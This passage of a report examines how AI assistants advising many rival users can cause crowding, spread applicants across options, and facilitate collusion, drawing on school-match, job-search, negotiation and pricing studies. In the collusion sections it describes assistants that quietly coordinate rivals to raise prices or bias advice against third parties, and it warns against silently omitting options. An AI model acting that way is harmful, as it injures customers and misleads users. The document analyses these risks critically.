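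The video may be more useful than the limit, because it discourages people from sending even one paper they can't explain, not just from sending 20. It resembles the costly letter in Spence's theory, since explaining a proof is fairly easy for someone who understands it and hard for someone who doesn't. Neither policy has a track record yet. STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, but because it introduced both policies together, the results won't show the effect of each one separately.

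ICLR, a larger conference that covers machine learning, has tried both a loose limit and a strict one. For 2027, it allows up to 20 papers per author, a number that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the year before. It also allows each author only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. According to ICLR, about 20% of the previous year's submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those came from people who had submitted several such papers. That is about 1,600 of roughly 20,000 submissions, so the strict limit could make a noticeable difference.

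| Selector | Limit per person | Before the limit | After the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 6 applications a year | Fewer than 33,640 per round | 33,640, then over 35,000 |
| STOC | 5 papers | About 800 | 1,665 |
| ICLR | 20 papers, or 1 with no qualified reviewer | About 20,000 | About 60,000 |

All three limits took effect while AI was making applications or papers much easier to write, so the increases don't show what the limits achieved. But limits of this size haven't been enough to bring the totals down.

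Limits on authors also have side effects. ICLR acknowledges that its one-paper rule gives experienced researchers a reason to offer their names to papers they did not work on. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) describes AI conferences that limit each author to a maximum of between 7 and 25 papers and typically reject a surplus paper if even one of its authors is over the limit. A student can then have a paper rejected because a senior co-author submitted too many others. Since July 2026, JPART, a public administration journal, has allowed each author only three manuscripts a year, and it similarly counts a manuscript against every listed author.

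A limit on applications also changes which help is most useful. A scientist who may send six a year gains more from an assistant that tells her frankly which six are worth sending and what is wrong with them than from one that can draft 40.

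## Spreading rivals across different options

An assistant that advises people on where to apply can sometimes help one user without hurting another, by directing applicants to places that would otherwise stay empty. To do this, it has to recommend different options to similar people, and each recommendation still has to be good for the person who gets it.

The five apprenticeships show how both can be true. The assistant recommended A, which had 60 places, to 186 of the 300 applicants, and 88 places at C, D and E stayed empty. Suppose 100 applicants have no science qualification and only A accepts people without one. The other 200 qualify for all five and like them about equally. If the assistant sends the 100 to A and divides the 200 among the other four in proportion to their 180 places, all 240 places fill. Each of the 100 has a 60% chance of a place, and each of the 200 has a 90% chance.

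If one of the 200 ignored the advice and applied to A, they would be the 101st applicant there and have a 59% chance of getting in. This would be worthwhile only if they valued a place at A at least about one and a half times as much as the place the assistant recommended. The test for varied advice is therefore regret, meaning how much more a user could have expected from a different recommendation. If that difference is large, the assistant has sent the user to a poor option, even if the overall result is good.

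Picking one of the five at random for each of the 200 would do worse. About 40 of them would go to A, and the people who can't go anywhere else would have a 43% chance instead of 60%.

### High school applications in New York

*Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, by Erica Chiang and colleagues at Cornell University and New York City's public schools, describes a system that does this for real applicants. About 72,000 students a year apply to some 900 programs at about 400 high schools. Students rank as many programs as they like, and a computer assigns each student to one program, much as Chile's system does. Programs publish their rules for ranking applicants, and a lottery number breaks ties.

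The city already tells students their chances of admission to most programs. "High" means at least 99%, "Low" means less than 1%, and "Medium" covers everything in between. Many students still never apply to strong programs near home that would admit them, and this is especially common among Black, Hispanic and low-income students.

Chiang and colleagues wanted to point such students to those programs. They counted a school as high-performing if it met set levels for graduation (at least 95% within four years), college readiness, and safety. A student could get a recommendation for a program at one of these schools only if they had a High chance of admission, could get there in 45 minutes or less, and attended a middle school that had sent less than 15% of its students to high-performing schools. About 11,500 students qualified for at least one of 56 programs.

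### Simulating recommendations without caps

The researchers had the previous year's ranked lists, lottery numbers and admission rules, so they could change some of the lists and run the match again. In their main simulation, 20% of the students who got recommendations put one of the recommended programs at the top of their list.

When the system recommended every suitable program to every eligible student, only 70% of the students who competed for a recommended program got in. At 50% take-up, 45% got in. The city had told all of them that their chance was at least 99%, which was accurate before other students received recommendations too.

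Students with the fewest options did worst. At 20% take-up, those with only one suitable program nearby got into it 51.6% of the time, compared with a 91.3% success rate for those with five or more. In areas with few strong programs, the system sends everyone to the same one. Bronx Latin, for example, was the only suitable program for 1,304 students.

A rejection does less harm in this match than in many contests, because the computer moves on to the next program on the student's list. It does more harm if the student trusts the 99% and lists nothing safer. The city also cared about its own credibility, since families who find that the "High" label was wrong may ignore it the next year.

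Recommendations that ignore each student's chances of admission do much worse. Earlier projects in the city gave every student at a middle school the same list. When Chiang and colleagues simulated that approach with their 56 programs, 41 programs rejected more than half of the applicants who followed the advice.

### Setting the caps and sharing out the recommendations

Their own method has two stages. In the first, they use last year's data to set a cap on the number of students to whom the system may recommend each program:

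1. Start with a cap so high that every eligible student can get the recommendation.
2. Share out recommendations under the current caps, assume that a certain share of students follow them, and run the match.
3. Check what fraction of the applicants with a High chance each program accepts. If it is below the target, lower that program's cap.
4. Repeat until every program meets the target and no cap changes.

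This takes about 24 hours of computing for 56 programs. The target was 80% in the simulations and 95% when the city used the system.

In the second stage, the system divides recommendations among this year's students without exceeding the caps. If student i gets kᵢ recommendations, the system chooses the allocation that maximizes the sum of √kᵢ over all students. Giving two recommendations to one student and none to another scores √2 + 0, or about 1.41, while giving one to each scores 2. The system therefore gives as many students as possible a first recommendation before giving anyone a second. A student can attend only one school, so a second recommendation is usually worth less than the first.

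| Take-up and method | Recommendations | Students reached | Acceptance rate | Students who got a recommended program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, no caps | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| 20%, caps only | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| 20%, caps and even sharing | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |
| 50%, no caps | 26,325 | 11,417 | 45% | 2,589 |
| 50%, caps only | 7,022 | 4,608 | 92% | 2,130 |
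| 50%, caps and even sharing | 7,021 | 6,227 | 80% | 2,515 |

At 20% take-up, the full method reaches about 1,600 fewer students than the system without caps, but gets more of them into a recommended program. At 50% take-up, it gets slightly fewer students in, but cuts rejections from roughly 3,200 to 600.

Sharing recommendations evenly matters most where options are scarce. In the parts of the city where Bronx Latin was the only suitable program, 9 students got in when the system used caps alone and 25 when it also shared recommendations evenly. Students elsewhere who could also have gone to Bronx Latin did better too, because the system pointed more of them to other programs. For students with only one suitable program anywhere, the success rate rose from 51.6% without caps to 76.2%.

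### The trial with families

In autumn 2025 the city used the method for 15 programs at 12 schools. The researchers randomly chose whether none, half or all of the eligible students at each middle school would receive recommendations. Parents of the students who received them got emails listing the programs and explaining that the student had a High chance at each. To be safe, the researchers set the caps as if 40% of students would follow the advice.

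Students in the control group had received no recommendations, which made a fair comparison difficult. Chiang and colleagues therefore reran the allocation as if the two groups had been swapped, to find out which programs each control student would have been recommended.

| | Recommendations (444 students) | Control (822 students) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied to a recommended program | 16.4% | 10.5% | 0.011 |
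| Got a place at one | 5.6% | 3.3% | 0.071 |

The emails clearly changed where some students applied. The gain in places is less certain, because a difference that large would arise fairly often by chance. No student in the treated group was rejected by a recommended program, so the drop from 16.4% to 5.6% came entirely from students who got into something they had ranked higher.

The lack of rejections in the trial is weak evidence for the caps, so the case for them still rests mainly on the simulations. Only 25 treated students reached the point where a recommended program had to accept or reject them, and a true rejection rate of about 11% could still have produced no rejections. In the control group, 27 out of 28 got in. The trial also involved few students for a city of this size and never compared capped emails with uncapped ones, so uncapped emails might have led to no rejections either.

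The trial also didn't show that the students who got places were better off. The schools that admitted the treated group didn't have significantly higher graduation rates than those that admitted the control group. In a survey, families most often said they ignored a recommendation because the program's subject didn't suit their child. A student who follows a recommendation without noticing such a mismatch could end up at a strong school that they enjoy less.

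When a full program admits new students, others must lose places. Chiang and colleagues protected applicants with a High chance and accepted that others would lose out. In the simulation with 20% take-up, the average acceptance rate for students with a Medium chance fell from 63.8% to 49.0%. The system moved places towards poorer students on average, but about three-quarters of the students who lost places were from low-income families or otherwise eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, compared with 86% of those who gained them.

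### Choosing a cap when take-up is uncertain

The basic calculation is simple. If a program has 20 spare places and 16% of the people who get a recommendation apply, the system can recommend it to

20/0.16 = 125 people.

If take-up is 25%, the same 125 recommendations lead about 31 people to apply for the 20 places, and 11 of them miss out. A cap of 80 recommendations would fill the places at 25% take-up, but at 16% only about 13 people would apply, leaving 7 places empty.

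Chance adds to the problem, because even if each of the 125 people has exactly a 16% probability of applying, more than 20 will apply about 44% of the time. Lowering the cap to 90 reduces that risk to about 5% but makes empty places more likely, so a provider has to decide whether rejections or empty places are worse. New York chose to avoid rejections because it had promised families a 99% chance. An employment service with many unfilled vacancies might prefer a few extra rejections to empty posts.

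The 16% includes students who would have applied without an email. In New York, 10.5% of the control group applied to such programs, so the emails added only about 6 applicants per 100 students. If the 20 places are those left over after the usual applicants, a cap based on 16% is too cautious. But advice can also spread. Students who got no email applied more often when half of the eligible students at their school had received one, perhaps because families talked to each other, though this could be chance.

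Caps also go out of date. When the researchers recalculated them with the next year's applications, the caps for 4 of the 15 programs fell to zero because those programs had become too popular even without recommendations. The average cap had been 144, and the average change, up or down, was 48. A provider that reused last year's caps would have recommended four programs for which the promise no longer held.

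### Matching everyone at once

Caps limit each option separately. Optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving things from many sources to many destinations at the lowest total cost, can instead match all users with all options in one calculation. An early example for jobs is a system by Mashayekhi, Lijffijt and colleagues (2023), in *ReCon*. It trains a recommender to minimize

error in predicting what users like + λ × cost of spreading them across vacancies.

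With λ at zero, the system is an ordinary recommender. As λ rises, it accepts somewhat worse matches to spread people more evenly. It tends to move the people who lose least by moving. In the two-school example where Ben valued the lesser school at 9 and Ana valued it at 6, it would recommend that school to Ben.

Mashayekhi and colleagues tested the system on ten days of past applications from the Flemish employment service and from CareerBuilder, an American job site. For some values of λ, recommendations spread over more vacancies and predicted people's actual applications about as well as before. No job seeker saw the recommendations, so the test can't show whether anyone would have followed them or found work. The calculation also gives every vacancy equal weight. A warehouse hiring 30 people should get more recommendations than a shop hiring one, so a real service would need to account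 for the number of openings.

### Recommending firms by weighted lottery in France

The French employment service has tried a version of this with real job seekers. *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with La Bonne Boîte, a public website that lists firms likely to hire even if they haven't advertised. The experiment, in late 2019, compared about 530,000 job seekers who were emailed links to specific firms with about 270,000 who got no emails.

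The researchers used a model of each local labor market to set the probability of recommending each firm to each job seeker, choosing the probabilities that would produce the most hires in total. The model gave higher probabilities to firms that were likely to hire many people, but it also accounted for the difficulty of changing occupation and the falling value of extra applications to the same firm. The researchers then drew each recommendation at random using these probabilities, so two electricians in the same town could get different firms, though both lists would lean towards firms with good hiring prospects.

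The emails raised the share of people who found short-term work by 0.14 percentage points, or about 1% (p = 0.09), and had no detectable effect on finding work overall. Take-up was the weak point, as job seekers applied to 7.3% of the firms recommended to them, and only about one percentage point of that was due to the emails. The firms were much better chosen than that result suggests, since about 1 in 143 applications to recommended firms led to a job, compared with 1 in 386 for firms on the website in general.

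Behaghel and colleagues also tested for crowding by recommending some firms to about 41 people each and others to about 85. Applications to the more heavily recommended firms succeeded 13% less often (p = 0.09). But few people followed the advice, so those firms received only about 4% more applications. Even if they hired nobody extra, that should have lowered the success rate by only about 4%, so much of the measured drop is probably chance. The drop is in the direction expected from crowding, but a provider can't use it to decide how strict a cap should be.

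### Quotas that follow unfilled places

A service that gets results quickly can use them to correct its recommendations, without predicting everything in advance. Timee, a Japanese app for one-off shifts, gives each shift to the first workers who apply. It used to recommend the jobs that workers were most likely to save as favorites. Many of those jobs were popular but offered few shifts, so workers who saved them rarely got a shift.

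In *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) gave each job a quota of recommendations based on how many places its employer offered in the previous round and how many went unfilled. Suppose a café and a warehouse share 200 recommendations. Each offered 10 places in the previous round, and the café filled all of them while the warehouse filled only 5. If each place offered scores one point and each unfilled place scores another, the café has 10 points and the warehouse has 15, so the café gets 80 recommendations and the warehouse gets 120.

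In simulations, these quotas raised the share of workers who found a shift in each round from 57.6% to 69.5%, and a faster version suitable for the live app reached 70.0%. A fixed, equal quota for every job reached 64.2%, so roughly half of the gain came from limiting popular jobs and half from responding to demand. When Timee introduced the faster version in one prefecture for a month, matches rose compared with a neighboring prefecture, but the share of offered places that workers filled did not detectably change. Because the comparison covered only two prefectures, a local event could explain some of the difference in matches. Still, Sekiya and colleagues show how much easier it is to spread workers across jobs when a service has daily data on its unfilled places.

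### Choosing at random among near-equal options

The simplest method is to score the options for each user, keep those nearly as good as the best, and choose one at random. This requires no data on other people. If the assistant has the number of places for each option, it can favor options with more places.

Deciding which options count as nearly as good as the best is difficult. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates researchers who use AI recommendations, and chooses at random from the top tenth of options. The top tenth of New York's 900 programs would be 90 programs, and the last of them could be far worse than the first. Limiting how much the user may lose is safer. For example, the assistant could consider only options whose expected value to the user is within 5% of the best. If a student lives near only one good school, that school may be the only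 option that qualifies, and the assistant should then recommend it every time.

The same simulation tests personalized recommendations as an alternative. These spread people out because their situations differ, and they can also suit each person better, which random choice does not do. An assistant should therefore ask about the user's interests, travel and finances first, and choose at random only among the remaining options. Ordinary software should make the random choice, since language models are poor at choosing randomly even when they can describe the right probabilities.

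### When everyone wants the same prize

None of these methods creates places. If all 300 applicants would accept only A, recommending C doesn't help them, and A still has 60 places. There is a limit even in New York, which has hundreds of programs. For the 15 programs in the trial, Chiang and colleagues calculated that perfect take-up could bring about 870 of nearly 5,000 eligible students into a recommended program before it began to push out others with a High chance. That is far more than the 42 who got in that year without recommendations, but more than 80% of the eligible students would still have needed other schools or new seats.

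When researchers are considering the same grant, the assistant can spread them out only before they decide to apply, for instance by mentioning another funder or a later round. After that, it can vary only the writing of their applications.

Varied writing can't raise the average chance of winning, but it can protect users from looking like copies of one another. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) models this as a kind of crowding. If X other people use the same model for the same task, and each pair of users has an extra risk Δ of getting overlapping ideas compared with people working without AI, the chance of at least one such overlap is about

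1 − e^(−XΔ).

Repetition can be common across a pile of letters even when it is rare between any two of them. If each pair carries a 1% extra risk of overlap, a user with 10 rivals on the same model has about a 10% chance of overlapping with at least one of them, and a user with 100 rivals has a 63% chance.

Starting from the user's own material is a better way to reduce Δ than handing out themes at random. Before drafting a letter for a laboratory job, the assistant can ask which experiment went wrong, what the applicant did next and why this laboratory appeals to them. Two applicants who answer honestly will seldom give the same details, and the details tell the employer more about each of them. An applicant who has little to say will get a thinner letter, which also tells the employer something. Random themes, such as perseverance for one applicant and teamwork for another, also reduce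 Δ, but they don't tell the employer more about the applicant. A random theme may also not suit the applicant, or may tempt them to invent a story for it.

Varying the writing doesn't justify holding back a stronger opening because the assistant has already given a similar one to somebody else.

### What a general chatbot doesn't know

New York's schools had every applicant's ranked list, the admission rules and the number of seats. The French service could check hires against declarations that employers must file by law. A general chatbot usually lacks four things:

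- Capacities. It may find last year's number of places on a website, but it seldom knows how many are still open.
- Rivals' choices. It doesn't know where other people are applying, including most of those it advised itself.
- Outcomes. Few users come back to report whether they got in, so it can't learn that its advice overfilled a course.
- Control over other assistants. If it sends fewer people to A, another company's assistant may send more.

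A provider can fill some of these gaps for a popular contest by counting its own recommendations, asking users whether they applied, and getting the number of places from the selector. Its cap should then cover only its own share of applicants. If half of A's usual applicants use the provider's assistant, the provider shouldn't plan as if all 60 places were available to them.

Timing is harder to manage. Chatbot users arrive one at a time over several weeks, and if the first 125 people who ask about a program use up its cap, anyone who asks later misses the recommendation. New York sent its emails in two batches and divided each cap between them in proportion to the number of students expected in each. A chatbot could similarly reserve part of each cap for later weeks, but Chiang and colleagues leave live recommendations like these to future work.

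Telling the assistant about capacity is another option. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), which simulates language models choosing among freight carriers, puts information about the carriers' capacity into the models' instructions. This is easy to imitate, but the same information may push every copy of a model toward the same choice, as Ezaki and colleagues found with their two roads. In their experiments with 480 people, those who shared the roads with AI agents increasingly took the road the agents avoided. A warning about crowding may therefore work better when the user makes the final choice than when an AI agent submits the application itself.

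Even without any of this data, a chatbot can give the user several suitable options instead of one, say which are likely to be crowded, and point to official tools that calculate admission chances. Where people can easily apply to as many options as they like, as in New York's match, it can suggest adding a less popular option below the favorite.

### What to tell a user sent to the less popular option

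The French emails told job seekers that a firm was likely to be interested in their profile or, for a different occupation, in "a profile close to yours". They didn't explain that the recommendation came from a model that accounted for other job seekers' needs, or that it depended partly on chance. This omission does little harm when the recommendation is a link to one more firm. It matters more for a student who can enter only one apprenticeship, because following the recommendation means giving up the alternatives.

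That student should learn that A exists, even if the cap for A is full. A list of suitable options that leaves out the most popular one without saying so looks complete, and the user has no reason to search further. New York's families could look up every program, and their chances at most of them, in the city's own application system, so an email that left a program out didn't hide it. A chatbot can hide an option by leaving it out, because its user may not look anywhere else.

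The assistant should also give the actual reason for its choice. It might write: "A and B both fit what you've told me. I suggest B because A had three applicants per place last year and I've recommended it to many people this month. If you'd still prefer A, I'll help you apply." If B is clearly worse for this user and the assistant suggests it only to reduce crowding at A, it must say so. Many users will then choose A, so the provider should measure how many users follow the suggestion when given the explanation, and set its caps accordingly.

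## Advising both sides of a deal and avoiding collusion

Most rival users never meet, and helping one barely affects the others. Two situations need stricter treatment. The first is when the assistant advises both sides of a negotiation, where each extra dollar for one user comes from the other. The second is when it helps rivals by getting them to compete less, at the expense of someone who isn't using it.

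### Two users haggling over a bicycle

Suppose a seller would accept $40 or more for a used bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $70. Any price in between leaves them better off by a combined $30. Both ask the same assistant how to bargain.

If both are flexible, they settle on $55 and each gains $15. If only one holds firm, that person gains $22 and the other $8. If both hold firm, the talks fail a third of the time, so each gains $10 on average.

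Holding firm is better for each user whatever the other does, so an assistant that considers each conversation separately will tell both to hold firm. Like Parfit's two lawyers, it will serve each client well but leave both worse off, with an average of $10 instead of $15.

The buyer and seller compete only over the price, and both lose if the sale falls through, so an assistant can help both by making a deal more likely. It must not use what one of them has revealed to get the other a better price, because it owes both the confidentiality that human advisers owe their clients. If the buyer learned that the seller would accept $40, the buyer could offer $41 and wait. The assistant can reasonably propose $55 to both if they have asked for a mediator, but a user who wants her own adviser should know that she isn't getting one.

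### Anthropic's market with Claude on both sides

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which the company's Claude models did all the bargaining. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend on their behalf. The agents advertised goods, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the office's messaging system, without consulting the employees again.

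The company ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know how the versions differed or which one would count. In the one that counted, which used only Opus, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

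The table shows how much better people did with Opus than with Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
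| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05, so the better model was worth about 12% or 13% of the price. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. When Anthropic asked participants to rank their results from the four versions, 17 of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other preferred what Opus got them, and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on prices once the researchers allowed for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for at the start. A user with a weaker model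 may not be able to make up for it by asking for tougher tactics.

### What a small group of volunteers can show

The participants volunteered, but each was randomly assigned a model in the mixed versions, so the comparison between the models is fair for this group. The gap might not be 13% for a house or a salary, because these were colleagues trading mostly cheap things with their employer's money, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive. The price estimates also cover only completed deals. If Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, that may explain some of the price gap.

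The evidence that people didn't notice is weaker than the evidence on prices. If 70% of people preferred Opus's results, a group of 28 would still give them 17 or fewer votes about one time in five. Even so, participants could see all four sets of results when they answered, and someone who sees only one deal has much less information.

A provider that sells a stronger model on a more expensive plan should take this seriously, because one person bears the whole loss in a negotiation, whereas the loss from one applicant's better cover letter might be spread over 99 rivals. The simplest remedy is to give both sides the same model whenever the provider knows it is acting for both. When it doesn't know, it can at least tell users on the cheaper plan that a stronger model may get better prices.

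### When one provider advises both players

Shaki and colleagues modeled a few AI systems advising large populations and worked out when shared advice can change the outcome of a game. They call each player's position in an encounter a role. A buyer and a seller have different roles, and so do two applicants for the same job.

Shared advice can create new equilibria only when a provider advises more than one role in the same interaction, because it then has to consider how its own clients affect each other. A provider that advises only buyers never has a client on the other side of the sale, so the best advice for each buyer is the same as if the buyers had separate advisers.

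Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets −2. If both defect, each gets −4. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −5. Two players with separate advisers both defect and each get −4.

Now suppose one provider advises 90% of the people in each role, a second provider advises the other 10%, and chance decides who meets whom. In equilibrium, the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate and the small one tells all of its clients to defect. Their clients' average results are

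large provider: 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3

small provider: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

The large provider can't improve on this. Telling everyone to defect would give its clients −4, and telling one role to cooperate and the other to defect would give them −2.7 on average. The small provider can't either, since its clients would average −2 if they cooperated.

Everyone does better than −4, but the small provider's clients gain most because they nearly always meet somebody who has been told to cooperate. In other games, size is an advantage. For example, when three players each choose 0 or 1 and those in the majority share a prize, the larger provider's clients always do better. To tell whether a provider's clients gain from shared advice, one therefore has to know the game as well as the provider's market share.

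The model assumes that people follow their provider's advice and never switch. This matters a great deal because any one client of the large provider who defected would average −0.4 instead of −2.3. The advice to cooperate is good for her only because the same provider gives it to most of the people she meets. Similarly, an assistant that told both sides to be flexible about the price of the bicycle would need to say that the advice depends on the other side getting it too, and to be sure that the other side was getting it.

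Shaki and colleagues also prove that providers that play the same game repeatedly can come very close to any achievable outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee by itself, including full cooperation. The providers maintain such an outcome by punishing any provider that deviates. They see what people did but not who advised them, so it is hard to work out whom to punish. In the proof, the providers take turns making occasional secret test moves. If another provider deviates at the same moment, the combined change is too large for the tester to have caused alone, which clears the tester.

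In these results, cooperation means only that the players do better. When the players are competing businesses, it can raise prices for their customers.

### When competing less harms somebody else

Two landlords each own 100 apartments and rent out 90 of them at $2,000 a month. If one landlord cuts the rent to $1,900, ten of the other's tenants move to the cheaper apartments. The monthly income of the landlord who cut the rent rises from $180,000 to $190,000, and the other's falls to $160,000. If both cut the rent to $1,900, a few more households can afford an apartment, so each landlord rents out 92 and receives $174,800.

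Each landlord earns more by cutting the rent, whether or not the other does, so both cut it. An assistant that advises both could tell them to stay at $2,000, and each would earn another $5,200 a month. But 180 tenants would each pay $100 more a month, a total of $18,000, which is more than the landlords' combined gain of $10,400. Four apartments that would otherwise have tenants would also stand empty.

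This is collusion, in which competitors coordinate to get better terms from the people they trade with. Who loses depends on which side of the market the assistant advises:

- Buyers lose when it persuades rival sellers to keep prices up.
- Sellers lose when it persuades rival bidders to hold back.
- Employers lose when it gets every suitable applicant to refuse anything below a certain salary, and workers lose when it gets employers to stop outbidding each other for staff.

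An assistant colludes when it advises an applicant to turn down an offer she would otherwise accept, on the understanding that her rivals will turn it down too. Telling her what similar jobs pay isn't collusion, because she can use the figure whether or not her rivals have it, and she can still accept less.

### Advertising agencies with competing clients

An adviser can produce this effect without any client asking for it. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) analyzes agencies that bid for several advertisers in the same auction. Search engines auction the advertising slots on a results page, and the highest bidder gets the best slot. In the most common format, each advertiser pays the next-highest bid for every click.

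In their example, five advertisers compete for four slots, which receive 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. A click is worth 5 to advertiser A, 4 to B, 3 to C, 2 to D and 1 to E. The table shows what each advertiser pays when all five bid independently and when A and C share an agency.

| Advertiser | Clicks | Pays when all are independent | Pays when A and C share an agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 × 3.15 = 63 | 20 × 2.90 = 58 |
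| B | 10 | 10 × 2.30 = 23 | 10 × 1.80 = 18 |
| C | 5 | 5 × 1.60 = 8 | 5 × 1.60 = 8 |
| D | 2 | 2 × 1.00 = 2 | 2 × 1.00 = 2 |
| Total | 37 | 96 | 86 |

The agency lowers C's bid from 2.30 to 1.80, which is still enough to keep the third slot. B's slot then costs less, so B has less reason to try for the top slot and lowers its bid from 3.15 to 2.90, which reduces the price A pays. The agency's clients save a total of 5, B also saves 5 without being a client, and the search engine loses 10.

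This would be hard to detect. The ads appear in the same order as before, and B gains as much as A, so comparing clients with other advertisers would reveal little. Decarolis and colleagues also show that the agency can choose bids that look exactly like those of independent advertisers who value clicks a little less. To detect it, the search engine would have to know which bidders share an agency. An agency that doesn't mind being detected can reduce the search engine's revenue further.

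Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) reports that Decarolis and Rovigatti found lower costs in keyword auctions after mergers between agencies that represented competing bidders. The finding is an association, and the agencies were run by people with an interest in saving their clients money. A chatbot that two advertisers happen to consult has less control over their bids than the agencies had, though an AI agent that places the bids itself would have as much.

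### The RealPage case

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used private information from competing landlords to set rents, and that some of its features limited rent cuts and aligned competitors' prices.

The department and the company proposed a settlement in November 2025. It lets RealPage go on recommending rents, but on these conditions:

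- The software can't use competitors' private information when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage can train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old.
- The models can't estimate the effect of location for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices.
- A monitor appointed by the court checks that it complies.

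A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth almost $360 million in those cases.

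Some government cases continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states has asked the North Carolina court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement makes their claims moot. The District of Columbia is also suing RealPage and several landlords, but a judge has cancelled the jury trial planned for 29 March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. The federal and renters' cases ended in settlements, so neither produced a verdict on whether the software broke the law.

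Unlike RealPage's software, a general chatbot usually lacks landlords' private records and wasn't built to set rents. But a provider could still let one landlord's figures influence the advice another gets, for instance by training on recent conversations. The settlement's conditions are a useful starting point for a provider that wants to prevent this. They cover the data the software uses and its tendency to resist price cuts. An auditor can test for that tendency without seeing any data.

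### An experiment with individualized advice

Landlords who all get the same recommended rent would be fairly easy to spot. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether advice can reduce competition even when each competitor gets a different recommendation.

They put 129 people into groups of three. Each person ran an imaginary firm for 25 rounds and chose how many units to produce in each round. The price was 100 minus the group's total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. If the two other firms produce Q units between them, a firm that produces q units earns

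q × (99 − Q − q).

A firm's profit is highest when its output is q = (99 − Q)/2, where Q is its rivals' combined output. In equilibrium, all three firms follow this rule, so each produces 24.75 units, the price is 25.75 and each earns about 613. If they all produced only 16.5 units, the price would be 50.50, each would earn about 817, and customers would pay almost twice as much per unit.

Some groups got no advice. In others, an algorithm calculated each person's best response to what the other two had produced in the previous round, and recommended roughly that amount. In a third set of groups, all three people saw the average of their three recommendations. In the last set, the researchers secretly lowered each person's individual recommendation by 8.25 units, the difference between 24.75 and 16.5.

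By the end of the experiment, people who got the lowered advice were producing about 6.1 fewer units than those with no advice and 3.4 fewer than those with accurate individual advice. The fitted averages imply final prices of about 35 with lowered advice, 25 with accurate individual advice and 17 with no advice. People who got the lowered advice earned clearly higher profits than those with no advice or shared advice. They also earned more than those with accurate individual advice, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086).

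The people in these groups could not talk to each other and did not know that the advice was biased. Each followed it to some extent, and imaginary customers paid more as a result. Giving people different advice therefore does not protect against collusion. An auditor who compared the recommendations would find three different numbers and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

The researchers built the bias in, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot would develop one. It lasted about 20 minutes and offered small prizes. No groups shared the lowered advice, so the experiment can't show whether individual or shared advice is worse. But such a bias could plausibly arise if a provider trained an assistant to raise its users' average profits and most of the firms in a market used it, because advice to produce less would then score well.

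Measuring an assistant's effect on all its users together captures the harm that rivals do each other, which judging each conversation alone would miss. But it can also reward the assistant for harming people who don't use it.

### Finding where the gain comes from

Before a provider coordinates rivals, it should ask where their gain would come from. It may come from filling places that would otherwise stay empty, or from a third party who pays more or gets less. Advice such as "you take this one and I'll send the other person to that one" can produce either kind of gain.

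In the two-school example, sending Ana and Ben to different schools raised their combined result from 10 to 16. The extra 6 comes from filling a seat that would have been empty, and neither school has fewer pupils than before. New York's caps on school recommendations pass the test for much the same reason, although some of the students who gained places displaced others.

Suppose Ana and Ben run delivery firms and two used vans are for sale at separate auctions. Ana would pay up to £10,000 for each van and Ben up to £9,000. Nobody else is interested, and neither seller will accept less than £4,000. If both bid at both auctions, Ana wins both vans for about £9,000 each. If the assistant tells each of them to stay out of the other's auction, each gets a van for £4,000.

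| | Applicants sent to different schools | Bidders kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Seats filled or vans sold without coordination | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Seats filled or vans sold with coordination | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Gain to Ana and Ben together | 6 | £9,000 |
| Effect on others | The lesser school gains a pupil | The sellers lose £10,000 |

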